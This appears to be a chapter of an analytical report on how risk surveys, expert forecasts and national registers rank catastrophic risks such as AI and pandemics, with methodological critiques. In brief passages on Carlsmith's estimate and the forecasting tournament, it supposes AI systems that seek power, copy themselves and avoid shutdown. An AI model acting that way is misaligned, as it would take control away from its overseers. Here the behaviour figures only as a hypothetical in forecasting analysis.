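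Severity scores are also not meant to include probability, but the phrase "likely impact" is ambiguous. One respondent could take it to mean the damage if the event happened, while another could give a lower score to an event that probably won't happen. Natural disasters unrelated to weather came last over ten years, even though the category includes asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions, some of which could do enormous damage. Respondents may have been thinking of ordinary earthquakes, or they may have lowered their scores because a large asteroid strike is so unlikely, and the score doesn't show which. Similarly, AI's score of 5.28 could mean a fairly bad outcome that respondents expect or a terrible one that they think improbable.

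In 2025 the Forum described biological terrorism and the misuse of gene editing as low-probability but high-impact risks. It gave biotechnology one of its three in-depth discussions of the coming decade, although frontier technologies ranked only 23rd. The editors evidently thought the subject deserved more attention than that rank suggested.

### Small differences in score, large differences in rank

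The risk in 19th place over ten years, geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against rivals), scored 4.57. Fourteen places therefore separate it from AI, but only 0.71 points on the scale, or about 0.05 points per place. If individual scores for a risk typically differ from the average by 1.5 points, an invented but plausible figure, and 1,105 people rate it, the standard error of the average is

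$$\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{1105}} \approx 0.045$$

which means that chance alone could easily move a risk by a place or two in the crowded middle of the table. This calculation assumes a random sample, and the Forum's network is not one, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Ranks in the middle of the list can be unstable. Crime and illicit economic activity rose 16 places on the ten-year ranking in 2025, to 15th, then fell 14 places in 2026, to 29th. The long-run danger from crime is unlikely to have grown and then shrunk so much within two years. The panel also grew between the two editions, from just over 900 people to more than 1,300. By comparison, the one-place changes for AI and surveillance mean very little.

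### AXA's experts and the public

A newer survey does show a large change from one year to the next. Between 14 May and 24 June 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries for AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026). Respondents chose and ranked five of 20 risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years.

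AI and big data, which share an entry, rose from fourth to first among the experts and from seventh to second among the public. It was the first time in the report's 13 editions that AI had led the experts' ranking. Climate change was second for the experts and first for the public.

According to *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026), an article in the French magazine L'ADN, 89% of the survey's "experts" come from AXA and the rest from its professional networks. AXA is an insurer, so they may know a great deal about assessing risk in general, but few are likely to be specialists in AI or virology. The survey mostly compares insurance staff with everyone else, and the two groups largely agree about AI.

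L'ADN also recommends caution about changes in rank, because AXA revised both the panel and the list of risks in 2026. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) covered 25 risks, while the new edition covers 20. Someone choosing five at random would therefore pick any given risk 25% of the time instead of 20%, which alone would not favour AI over climate change. But people who would have chosen one of the missing risks had to choose something else, and if they tended to choose AI, part of its rise came from the new list. AXA also added an entry for social fragmentation, which the experts ranked in their top ten that year.

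AXA's experts and existential-risk researchers both put AI at or near the top, but largely for different reasons, so the reasons are more informative than the rank. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports that the most common reason for choosing AI, given by 34% of both experts and the public, was the danger to human rights from bias and misuse of data. Jobs came next, at 28% of experts and 30% of the public, followed by the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions. None of these three concerns is loss of control over a superhuman system.

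The Korean news report *기후변화보다 AI가 더 위험* (이, 2026) gives the experts' top ten in full, and none of the entries is for biotechnology, nanotechnology or surveillance. The entry for AI and big data probably captures some of the concern about surveillance, since it covers the misuse of personal data.

The worldwide ranking also does not show regional differences. European experts put geopolitical instability first and AI third. iAfrica's *Moroccan Experts Rank Cyber Risk Ahead of AI* reports that in Morocco the 129 experts put cyber risks first and AI second, while the public put pandemics and infectious diseases first and AI fourth.

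### Likelihood and severity in the United Nations survey

For the *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025), the United Nations tried to fix one of the main defects of a severity ranking by asking about likelihood and severity separately. Its staff began with more than 100 risks from over 40 earlier reports, had researchers at the University of Denver assess them, and reduced them to 28. Between February and May 2024, officials, academics, business people and members of civil society organisations rated each risk from 1 to 7 for how likely it was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, and from 1 to 7 for how severe the impact would be if it occurred. The United Nations kept 1,111 responses and combined the two ratings into a score for "importance". The published scores fit multiplying the two ratings, which would give a maximum of 49.

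The words "if they were to occur" remove the ambiguity in the Forum's question. The United Nations (2024) questionnaire also let respondents answer "don't know", which is sensible when few people can judge all 28 subjects.

Inaction on climate change came first, with a score of 37.2. AI and frontier technologies share an entry, which came 17th with 31.0. Biorisks, meaning outbreaks of natural, accidental or deliberate origin, came 11th with 32.3, just ahead of a new pandemic. Weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons, came 16th. The list has no entry for nanotechnology or surveillance. The closest entry to surveillance is power concentration driven by technology, which came 19th with 30.8, but it also covers the influence of private companies. The scores are again close together, with only 1.5 points between 11th and 19th place.

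A rating from 1 to 7 is not a probability, so multiplying ratings for likelihood and severity can rank dangers differently from their expected death tolls. For example, a danger with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million, while one that is almost certain to kill a million people has an expected toll of about one million. A respondent might reasonably rate the first 1 for likelihood and 7 for severity, and the second 7 for likelihood and 5 for severity. Multiplying gives the first a score of 7 and the second a score of 35. The method therefore favours familiar and probable harms. This may be one reason why space-based events, which include asteroid impacts, came last.

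The same survey also led to a much more alarming headline about AI, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. The headline was based on a question about when respondents expected each risk to have a significant negative impact on a large part of humanity. For AI and frontier technologies, 42% chose the next one to seven years, the highest share for that period. This figure measures expected timing, not how serious respondents thought the risk was, and it leaves out everyone who thought the risk had already arrived. Since 84% said that about misinformation, at most 16% could have placed it between 2025 and 2031, however serious they thought it was.

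### Who answers, and when

All three organisations chose whom to invite, which affects the results. Business people make up 38% of the Forum's respondents but fewer than 10% of the United Nations'. About 56% of the Forum's respondents live in Europe or Northern America and under 6% in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 46% and 20% in the United Nations survey. These differences matter because respondents disagree. In the United Nations survey, AI reached the top ten in only two of seven regions, eastern and south-eastern Asia, and North Africa with western Asia. An organisation that invited more people from those regions would probably have placed AI higher.

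Recent news also affects the answers. AXA warned of this, Infobae reports, because Ipsos questioned people during heatwaves in western Europe, fears about Ebola and hantavirus, and tensions in the Middle East that raised energy prices. Energy did rise in the ranking. In the Forum's survey, geoeconomic confrontation climbed eight places on the two-year list after a year of trade disputes. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) reports that extreme weather led that list in 2022 and the cost of living in 2023.

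Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. A trade war that has just begun is a good reason to expect trouble over the next two years, and new evidence about a technology should change people's opinions of it. According to L'ADN, AI rose from 14th to 4th among AXA's experts in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave them real evidence of what AI could do. The sensitivity is harder to justify when a passing event moves a risk up a ten-year ranking, or when a risk falls simply because journalists have stopped writing about it. Experts are especially likely to rank an engineered pandemic too low for this reason, since none has yet happened to put the risk in the news.

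The surveys also go out of date quickly. The Forum's respondents answered in the late summer of 2025 and the United Nations' in the first half of 2024, so only AXA's survey reflects opinion in 2026. Treating the three as simultaneous would exaggerate how much the panels disagree about AI.

Changes to the entries make trends even harder to read. In 2022 the Forum ranked "adverse tech advances" 8th over ten years, but its 2026 list instead has AI in 5th place and frontier technologies in 25th. The difference between 8th and 5th place doesn't show a rise in concern about AI, because the two entries cover different subjects. The Forum says it keeps the basic concept of each risk broadly consistent between editions, but its latest change replaced "cyber espionage and warfare" with a wider name, "cyber insecurity", which also suggests ordinary fraud and theft.

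### What the surveys are good for

These criticisms are serious only if the rankings are meant to measure danger. The Forum writes that its report does not offer predictions. The United Nations argues that perceptions are worth studying because they influence priorities and determine which policies people will support, however good the technical assessments are. This argument is strong, because a finance minister who thinks AI is a problem for the 2030s will probably not pay for inspectors now, whether or not the minister is right.

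On this reading, the gap between 30th and 5th place suggests that many influential people expect AI to become dangerous but think there is time to prepare. Someone trying to pass a law on AI would need to know that, and would want to argue about timing as well as severity. The low ranks for biological weapons and frontier technologies also show that existential-risk researchers are still far from persuading this audience about engineered pandemics.

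Questions about preparedness may be the most valuable part of these surveys. Only 9% of the AXA experts who chose AI thought the authorities were well prepared for it, and in Europe only 3% did. The worldwide figure was 7% in 2023 and 11% in 2025, so confidence has stayed low despite the European Union's AI Act. The United Nations identified 11 "global vulnerabilities", important risks for which international institutions are poorly prepared. Biorisks and a new pandemic were among them, as were AI and frontier technologies, despite ranking only 17th for importance.

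A survey can also reach people whom the usual list-building procedures miss. The small circle of researchers behind many catastrophic-risk lists includes few insurers or business leaders from sub-Saharan Africa, who may notice practical harms that the researchers do not. But these ranks are a poor basis for dividing a budget. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines against an engineered virus needs estimates of how likely the virus is and how many people it could kill, which are closer to what forecasting tournaments collect.

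## Ranking by estimated probability

Humanity has never gone extinct, so existential-risk researchers can't estimate how likely each danger is by counting past cases, which would give a frequentist probability. Most of them instead use subjective probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes that an event will happen, given the evidence.

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, distinguish three uses for probability estimates. An insurer who has to predict losses needs an accurate figure. Someone setting priorities may only need to know which risk is more likely. People who want to coordinate their work may only need to agree that a risk is above some minimum. Estimates that were all ten times too high could therefore still produce a correct ranking. The ranking could be wrong if the error were larger for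 some risks than for others, which is likely because there is a long geological record of asteroid impacts and no such record for advanced AI.

### Where the numbers come from

The simplest method is to extrapolate from smaller events. For biological attacks, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that deaths follow a power law, according to Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. In its basic form, the chance that an attack kills more than $x$ people is

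$$P(\text{deaths} > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where $x_0$ is the size of the smallest attack that counts and $\alpha$ sets how quickly larger attacks become rarer. Suppose $x_0$ is 1,000 deaths, and a researcher wants the chance of 800 million. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, about one attack in 900 would be that deadly. If $\alpha$ is 1, the figure is one in 800,000. Both values are invented, but a researcher has to estimate $\alpha$ from a handful of much smaller attacks, and the answer depends heavily on it.

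A model breaks an unprecedented event into steps and multiplies their probabilities. To estimate the risk from experiments that make influenza more dangerous, a researcher can multiply the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then escapes into the population. Fouchier used the same model as Lipsitch and Inglesby but read the historical record differently, and Beard and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

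Joseph Carlsmith's estimate for AI also multiplies steps. Rose Hadshar, who summarised forecasts of AI risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, sets out his four premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically (65%). People will have strong incentives to use them (80%). Systems that seek power in unintended ways will be much easier to build than safe ones, and will look attractive enough to use anyway (40%). Some of these systems will then do serious damage, on the order of a trillion dollars (65%). The result is

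$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \approx 0.135$$

or about 14%. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%. His method lets a critic see exactly where to disagree, since someone who lowers the third premise to 10% gets about 3%. But every input is still Carlsmith's own judgement.

It is hard to estimate these probabilities without relying on judgement. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source on AI. Researchers can take one person's opinion, average several people's opinions in a poll, or use structured elicitation, in which specialists explain their answers and revise them. Delphi surveys keep the specialists anonymous to one another, but in a newer procedure called IDEA, they argue directly and then submit their final estimates anonymously.

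Structured questions can help when specialists reject the question itself. David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, and many disputed that it could ever happen. He then pressed them for a fundamental reason why not, and asked what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health services could always stop it. The experts nevertheless refused to let him quote them, because they thought even discussing the subject could damage their reputations.

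### Three sets of estimates before the tournament

In July 2008, Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg informally polled participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
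|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

AI ranks seventh out of eight risks for a million deaths but joint first for extinction, while natural pandemics fall from second to seventh. The median estimate for AI is 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, so the participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median falls a hundredfold between those two thresholds. Using the same estimates, the choice of harm threshold can therefore determine whether AI ranks near the top or the bottom of a list.

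The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, which would push the medians up. The respondents were also attending a conference on global catastrophe, so they were probably more worried than most people. Several pointed out that the poll omitted the risk of a totalitarian world government, so it has no estimate for the danger that puts surveillance on other lists.

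Pamlin and Armstrong attached probabilities to the risks they selected for their 2015 list and called them "placeholder estimates", to be improved later. They treated the collapse of civilisation separately from "infinite impact", in which humanity dies out or never recovers. For infinite impact, they gave supervolcanoes 0.00003% and AI 0 to 10%, but gave no number for ecological catastrophe because too many of the possible sequences of events were unknown. Their figure for biological risk was 0.01% by 2115, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the 2022 tournament's results on biology. The range for AI is too wide to rank, since it runs from zero to a thousand times the biological figure. It honestly reflected how little they knew, but Beard and colleagues criticised them for not explaining how they had reached their probabilities, and suggested a Delphi or IDEA exercise for any update.

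Ord's 2020 estimates are one person's considered judgement. He put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, one in a thousand from nuclear war, one in ten thousand from natural pandemics, and one in six from all causes combined. These estimates cover any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, so they should be somewhat higher than estimates of extinction alone. They differ from the 2008 poll's estimates in relative as well as absolute size. Ord thought an engineered pandemic over thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the Oxford participants thought it only twice as likely to cause extinction.

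### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out whether people who disagreed about these risks could persuade one another. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who had a measured record of accurate predictions on short-range questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They considered 59 questions in four stages:

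1. Participants made forecasts on their own.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers combined the two groups in mixed teams.
4. Each team saw another team's arguments, and participants made their final forecasts.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to weigh the benefits of science against the danger of biological catastrophe. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

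The median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. For catastrophe from any cause, the median was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The next table adds the other main results, with Ord's figures for comparison. The experts' column gives the median among specialists in each row's subject, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

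| Risk | Catastrophe by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, experts | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Pathogens, engineered and natural | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% | 3.3% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

As in 2008, the ranking depends on the threshold. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They seem to have thought an AI catastrophe much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing their median extinction estimates by their median catastrophe estimates gives a chance of about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons. The same calculation for the AI experts gives 25% for AI. These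 ratios of medians are only rough, but the two groups seem to have had fairly similar views of how deadly an AI catastrophe would be, and to have disagreed much more about whether one would happen.

The superforecasters disagreed with Ord even more about biology than about AI. His estimate for engineered pandemics is 330 times their 0.01%, while his estimate for AI is 26 times theirs. The biological figures are also the weakest in the tournament. The organisers kept the questions on catastrophic pathogens out of the debate and asked them only in surveys before and after it, because they feared that participants would invent and write down dangerous ideas. Only seven biology experts completed the final survey.

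The organisers also needed a way to reward accuracy on questions that would take decades to settle, and on extinction, since nobody would be alive to receive a prize for predicting it correctly. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the other participants will forecast. The people who were best at this gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for AI catastrophe was 3% among AI experts in the top fifth, compared with 12% among all AI experts, though the top group contained only five people. Hadshar notes some evidence that the method identifies people who are accurate over short periods, but its value over long ones is unknown. The method also gives full marks to someone who perfectly predicts the other participants' answers, even if those answers are wrong. The superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at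 predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have talked to for years.

### Why debate changed few minds

Despite four months of discussion and cash prizes for persuasive arguments, neither side moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had carefully updated on each new piece of evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence to support what they already believed, especially on questions where no result would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. This is suggestive, but someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive late would also make moderate short-range forecasts and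 extreme long-range ones.

Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. In an account quoted on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype, and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant said replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

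The institute therefore tried again with 22 people who held more extreme views. One group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the other at 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject but did not converge, although Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he explains that the institute also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the disagreement. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

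One of these possible events shows why the figure is so small. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if independent evaluators found that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave this only a 1% chance of happening by 2030. For their beliefs to be consistent, their estimate if it did not happen would have to be

$$\frac{0.1\% - 0.01 \times 1\%}{0.99} \approx 0.09\%$$

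They were prepared to become ten times as worried, but they were almost certain that they would end up slightly less worried than before.

Karger concludes that the groups differ in their long-run expectations and in more general beliefs about how fragile the world is. Results from the tournament give some support for this. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biology, which a specific belief about machine learning could not explain.

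The sceptics still saw a substantial risk from AI in the long run. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI systems arriving by 2100 at about 90%. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics saw 30%. These outcomes included extinction but also the loss of half the population together with a large fall in well-being, so the figures cover more than the forecasts for 2100. Even so, much of the dispute was about when AI would become dangerous. That timing decides where AI ranks on a list that stops at 2100, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to start research on AI safety, because the research may take decades.

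### How the short-range forecasts fared

The institute has since checked the forecasts on 38 questions and reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
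| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On green technology, they made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate.

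The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extrapolating the trend.

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for 2025 with results on five benchmarks. The median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and on FrontierMath, which tests difficult mathematics. It was fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others wrongly expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores.

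It is tempting to conclude that the experts were also right about catastrophe. But a forecast of catastrophe has two parts:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{advanced AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{advanced AI})$$

Rapid progress bears mostly on the first part, and the superforecasters already thought advanced AI likely by 2100. Alexander reads their forecasts as implying a roughly 80% chance. If that rose to 100% and nothing else changed, their extinction estimate would increase from 0.38% to only about 0.48%.

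Faster progress could also affect the second part by leaving people less time to make AI safe. The organisers tested this in a survey after the tournament that asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen once advanced AI existed, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

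It is reasonable to suspect that superforecasters who misjudged what AI could do within three years also misjudged how hard it would be to control. However, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk. This is weak evidence too, since only a few of the questions were about AI. More results are due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

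### Estimates since the tournament

*The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate of extinction from AI within 100 years was 14.4%. The tournament's figures are medians, so they are not directly comparable with this one. If five people answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 95%, the median would be 5%, but the highest answer would raise the mean to 24%. AI researchers do disagree that widely. Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.9%, Paul Christiano at 46%, and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Many such estimates don't specify a date or define the outcome, so one person may mean extinction within a century and another a permanent loss of human control at any time.

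*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, examines the sources of these differences. Many respondents were skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and those who knew least about these ideas were the least worried. Learning about AI safety may have made people worry, or people who were already worried may have chosen to read about it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that "AI expert" is too broad a label. A panel of people who build AI systems would probably produce a different median from a panel of people who study how such systems fail.

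*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a more recent estimate from the forecasting website Metaculus, where the mean probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. AI contributed about three percentage points, and nuclear war, engineered pandemics and all other risks contributed about two. The AI figure matches the AI experts' median in 2022 and is about eight times the superforecasters'. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given estimates of around 10% to 25% in interviews while continuing to develop the technology.

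### Who does the estimating

The people who produce these estimates are unrepresentative of both the public and specialists. The institute recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk and through an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI risk as one of its main causes. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams warns readers not to treat the biology experts as representative of their profession.

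Even mild selection can change a median a lot. Suppose 40% of specialists put a risk at 10% and the other 60% put it at 1%, so the median is 1%. If those who say 10% are three times as likely to accept an invitation to a long tournament, they will make up two thirds of the panel and its median will be 10%, even though nobody has changed their mind or argued badly. Including more kinds of people would make it easier to notice when an answer depends on who is on the panel, though it would not necessarily make the probabilities more accurate.

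But selection does not fully explain AI's high place. The superforecasters had much weaker ties to effective altruism and gave much lower estimates, yet they still ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. AI's rank is therefore more robust than the percentages. For engineered pandemics, even the rank is in doubt, since Ord places them far above nuclear war and the superforecasters place them well below it.

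The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. The institute also surveyed the public, and found that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. A percentage sign may lead people to choose a number between 1 and 99. One of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, since most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But the tournament did not test this, and even an effect a thousandth as large would change estimates by a factor of a thousand.

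### How good the methods are

Beard and colleagues rated ten estimation methods on four criteria: rigour (how well the method uses the available evidence), how well it handles uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy. Their ratings for seven of the methods follow.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
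| Fault trees, which map the combinations of failures behind a disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion polls of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

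By these ratings, Ord's estimates and the 2008 poll used two of the weaker methods. Beard and colleagues thought that AI in particular needed structured elicitation, and the tournament two years later largely followed that advice. It gave researchers better arguments and a clearer record of the disagreement, but it produced two median estimates for AI, one several times the other. Beard and colleagues had also noted that superforecasters are much less accurate on questions about events more than 12 months away, and the tournament's main questions had a 78-year horizon.

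Rowe and Beard are most critical of how researchers use the numbers. They found that people in the field still quoted weak or discredited estimates when better ones existed. Many authors also didn't explain their reasoning or state their uncertainty, though this would have taken little effort, because they feared looking less credible. As an example of an honest statement, Rowe and Beard say with 90% confidence that the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. They argue that policymakers should act on such a wide range rather than dismiss it as ignorance, since a danger that could be as high as 7% a year deserves attention until someone can rule that out.

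Baum replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that methods rated easier to use tend to be rated worse for the quality of their results. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted this but maintained that researchers could easily improve both. Baum also stressed that the probability of an existential catastrophe combines the probability that an event such as a nuclear war happens with the probability that it is severe enough to count as one. Researchers know little about the second probability because it depends on how survivors would cope.

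He argues that a number is worth producing only if it could change a decision. If a measure reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, people should take it whether the risk is 0.4% or 12%. The people who make the important decisions often do so without such figures, and may learn more from the analysis behind an estimate than from the estimate.

The tournament's participants behaved much as one would expect from this argument. Before and after the tournament, the organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear weapons. The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than the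 experts did, and only about half as likely as a nuclear one, but they apparently also thought that too few people were working to prevent it.

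## How governments assess the same risks

Several governments publish national risk registers, which compare risks such as floods, epidemics and cyberattacks to help the government prepare for them. The officials who compile a register are planning for emergencies in one country, so they start from what hospitals, fire services and power companies might have to deal with. In the 2026 editions of the British and Swiss registers, a pandemic is at the top of the scored risks and AI has no score.

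### Likelihood and impact in Britain

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of an internal security assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the assessments. Each risk that could strike suddenly gets two scores, which determine its position on a grid.

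| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy and the international order. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens within five years, or within two years if it is malicious, because malicious threats change faster.

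The two periods make it harder to compare an accident with an attack. Suppose that a leak from a laboratory and a deliberate release of the same virus each have a 2.5% chance of happening in any year. The leak's chance over five years is

$$1 - 0.975^5 \approx 11.9\%$$

which scores 4. The attack's chance over two years is about 4.9%, which scores 3. The attack is one row lower on the grid although it is just as likely.

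The grid has advantages. Officials only need to choose a probability band rather than an exact figure, and people who disagree about the details can often agree on the band. Planners can also see at once that a likely, severe event deserves more attention than an unlikely, mild one.

### What the grid loses

Suppose the top impact band is "over 1,000 deaths". Risk A has a one-in-ten yearly chance of killing 1,500 people, and risk B has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing ten million. The table uses the British likelihood bands over five years.

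| Risk | Chance over five years | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 5 | 5 | 150 |
| B | 0.5% | 2 | 5 | 10,000 |

A ranks above B, although B has about 67 times the expected deaths. Both risks are in the top band, which has no upper limit, so only their likelihood determines which ranks higher.

More bands would help. If a new impact band began at every tenfold increase in deaths, B would be four bands above A. If the likelihood bands also rose in tenfold steps, planners could add the two scores and get roughly the right order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

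$$\log(\text{probability} \times \text{deaths}) = \log(\text{probability}) + \log(\text{deaths})$$

B loses two steps on likelihood and gains four on impact, so it would come out ahead.

Risks in the same corner of a grid can differ greatly in size. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study national risk assessments, give an example in which three risks cluster in the highest-priority region, although one has 20 times the expected deaths of another. A reader might notice this on a scatterplot with labelled logarithmic axes, but not on the coloured squares that many registers use. Boyd and Wilson add that national assessments seldom include global catastrophes.

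Excluding extreme scenarios makes sense for planners deciding how many hospital beds to keep in reserve, since no country can keep enough for every imaginable disaster. But it is a poor way to find dangers to civilisation, because most of those dangers are extreme.

### Britain scores pandemics but not AI

The UK government gives a future pandemic an impact score of 5 and a likelihood of 5–25%, assuming that up to half the population develops symptoms. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, identifies a pandemic and the loss of drinking water as the two most severe risks in the new edition of the government's assessment. UKHSA, the country's health security agency, also considers respiratory infections with pandemic potential the greatest threat in its 2026 assessment.

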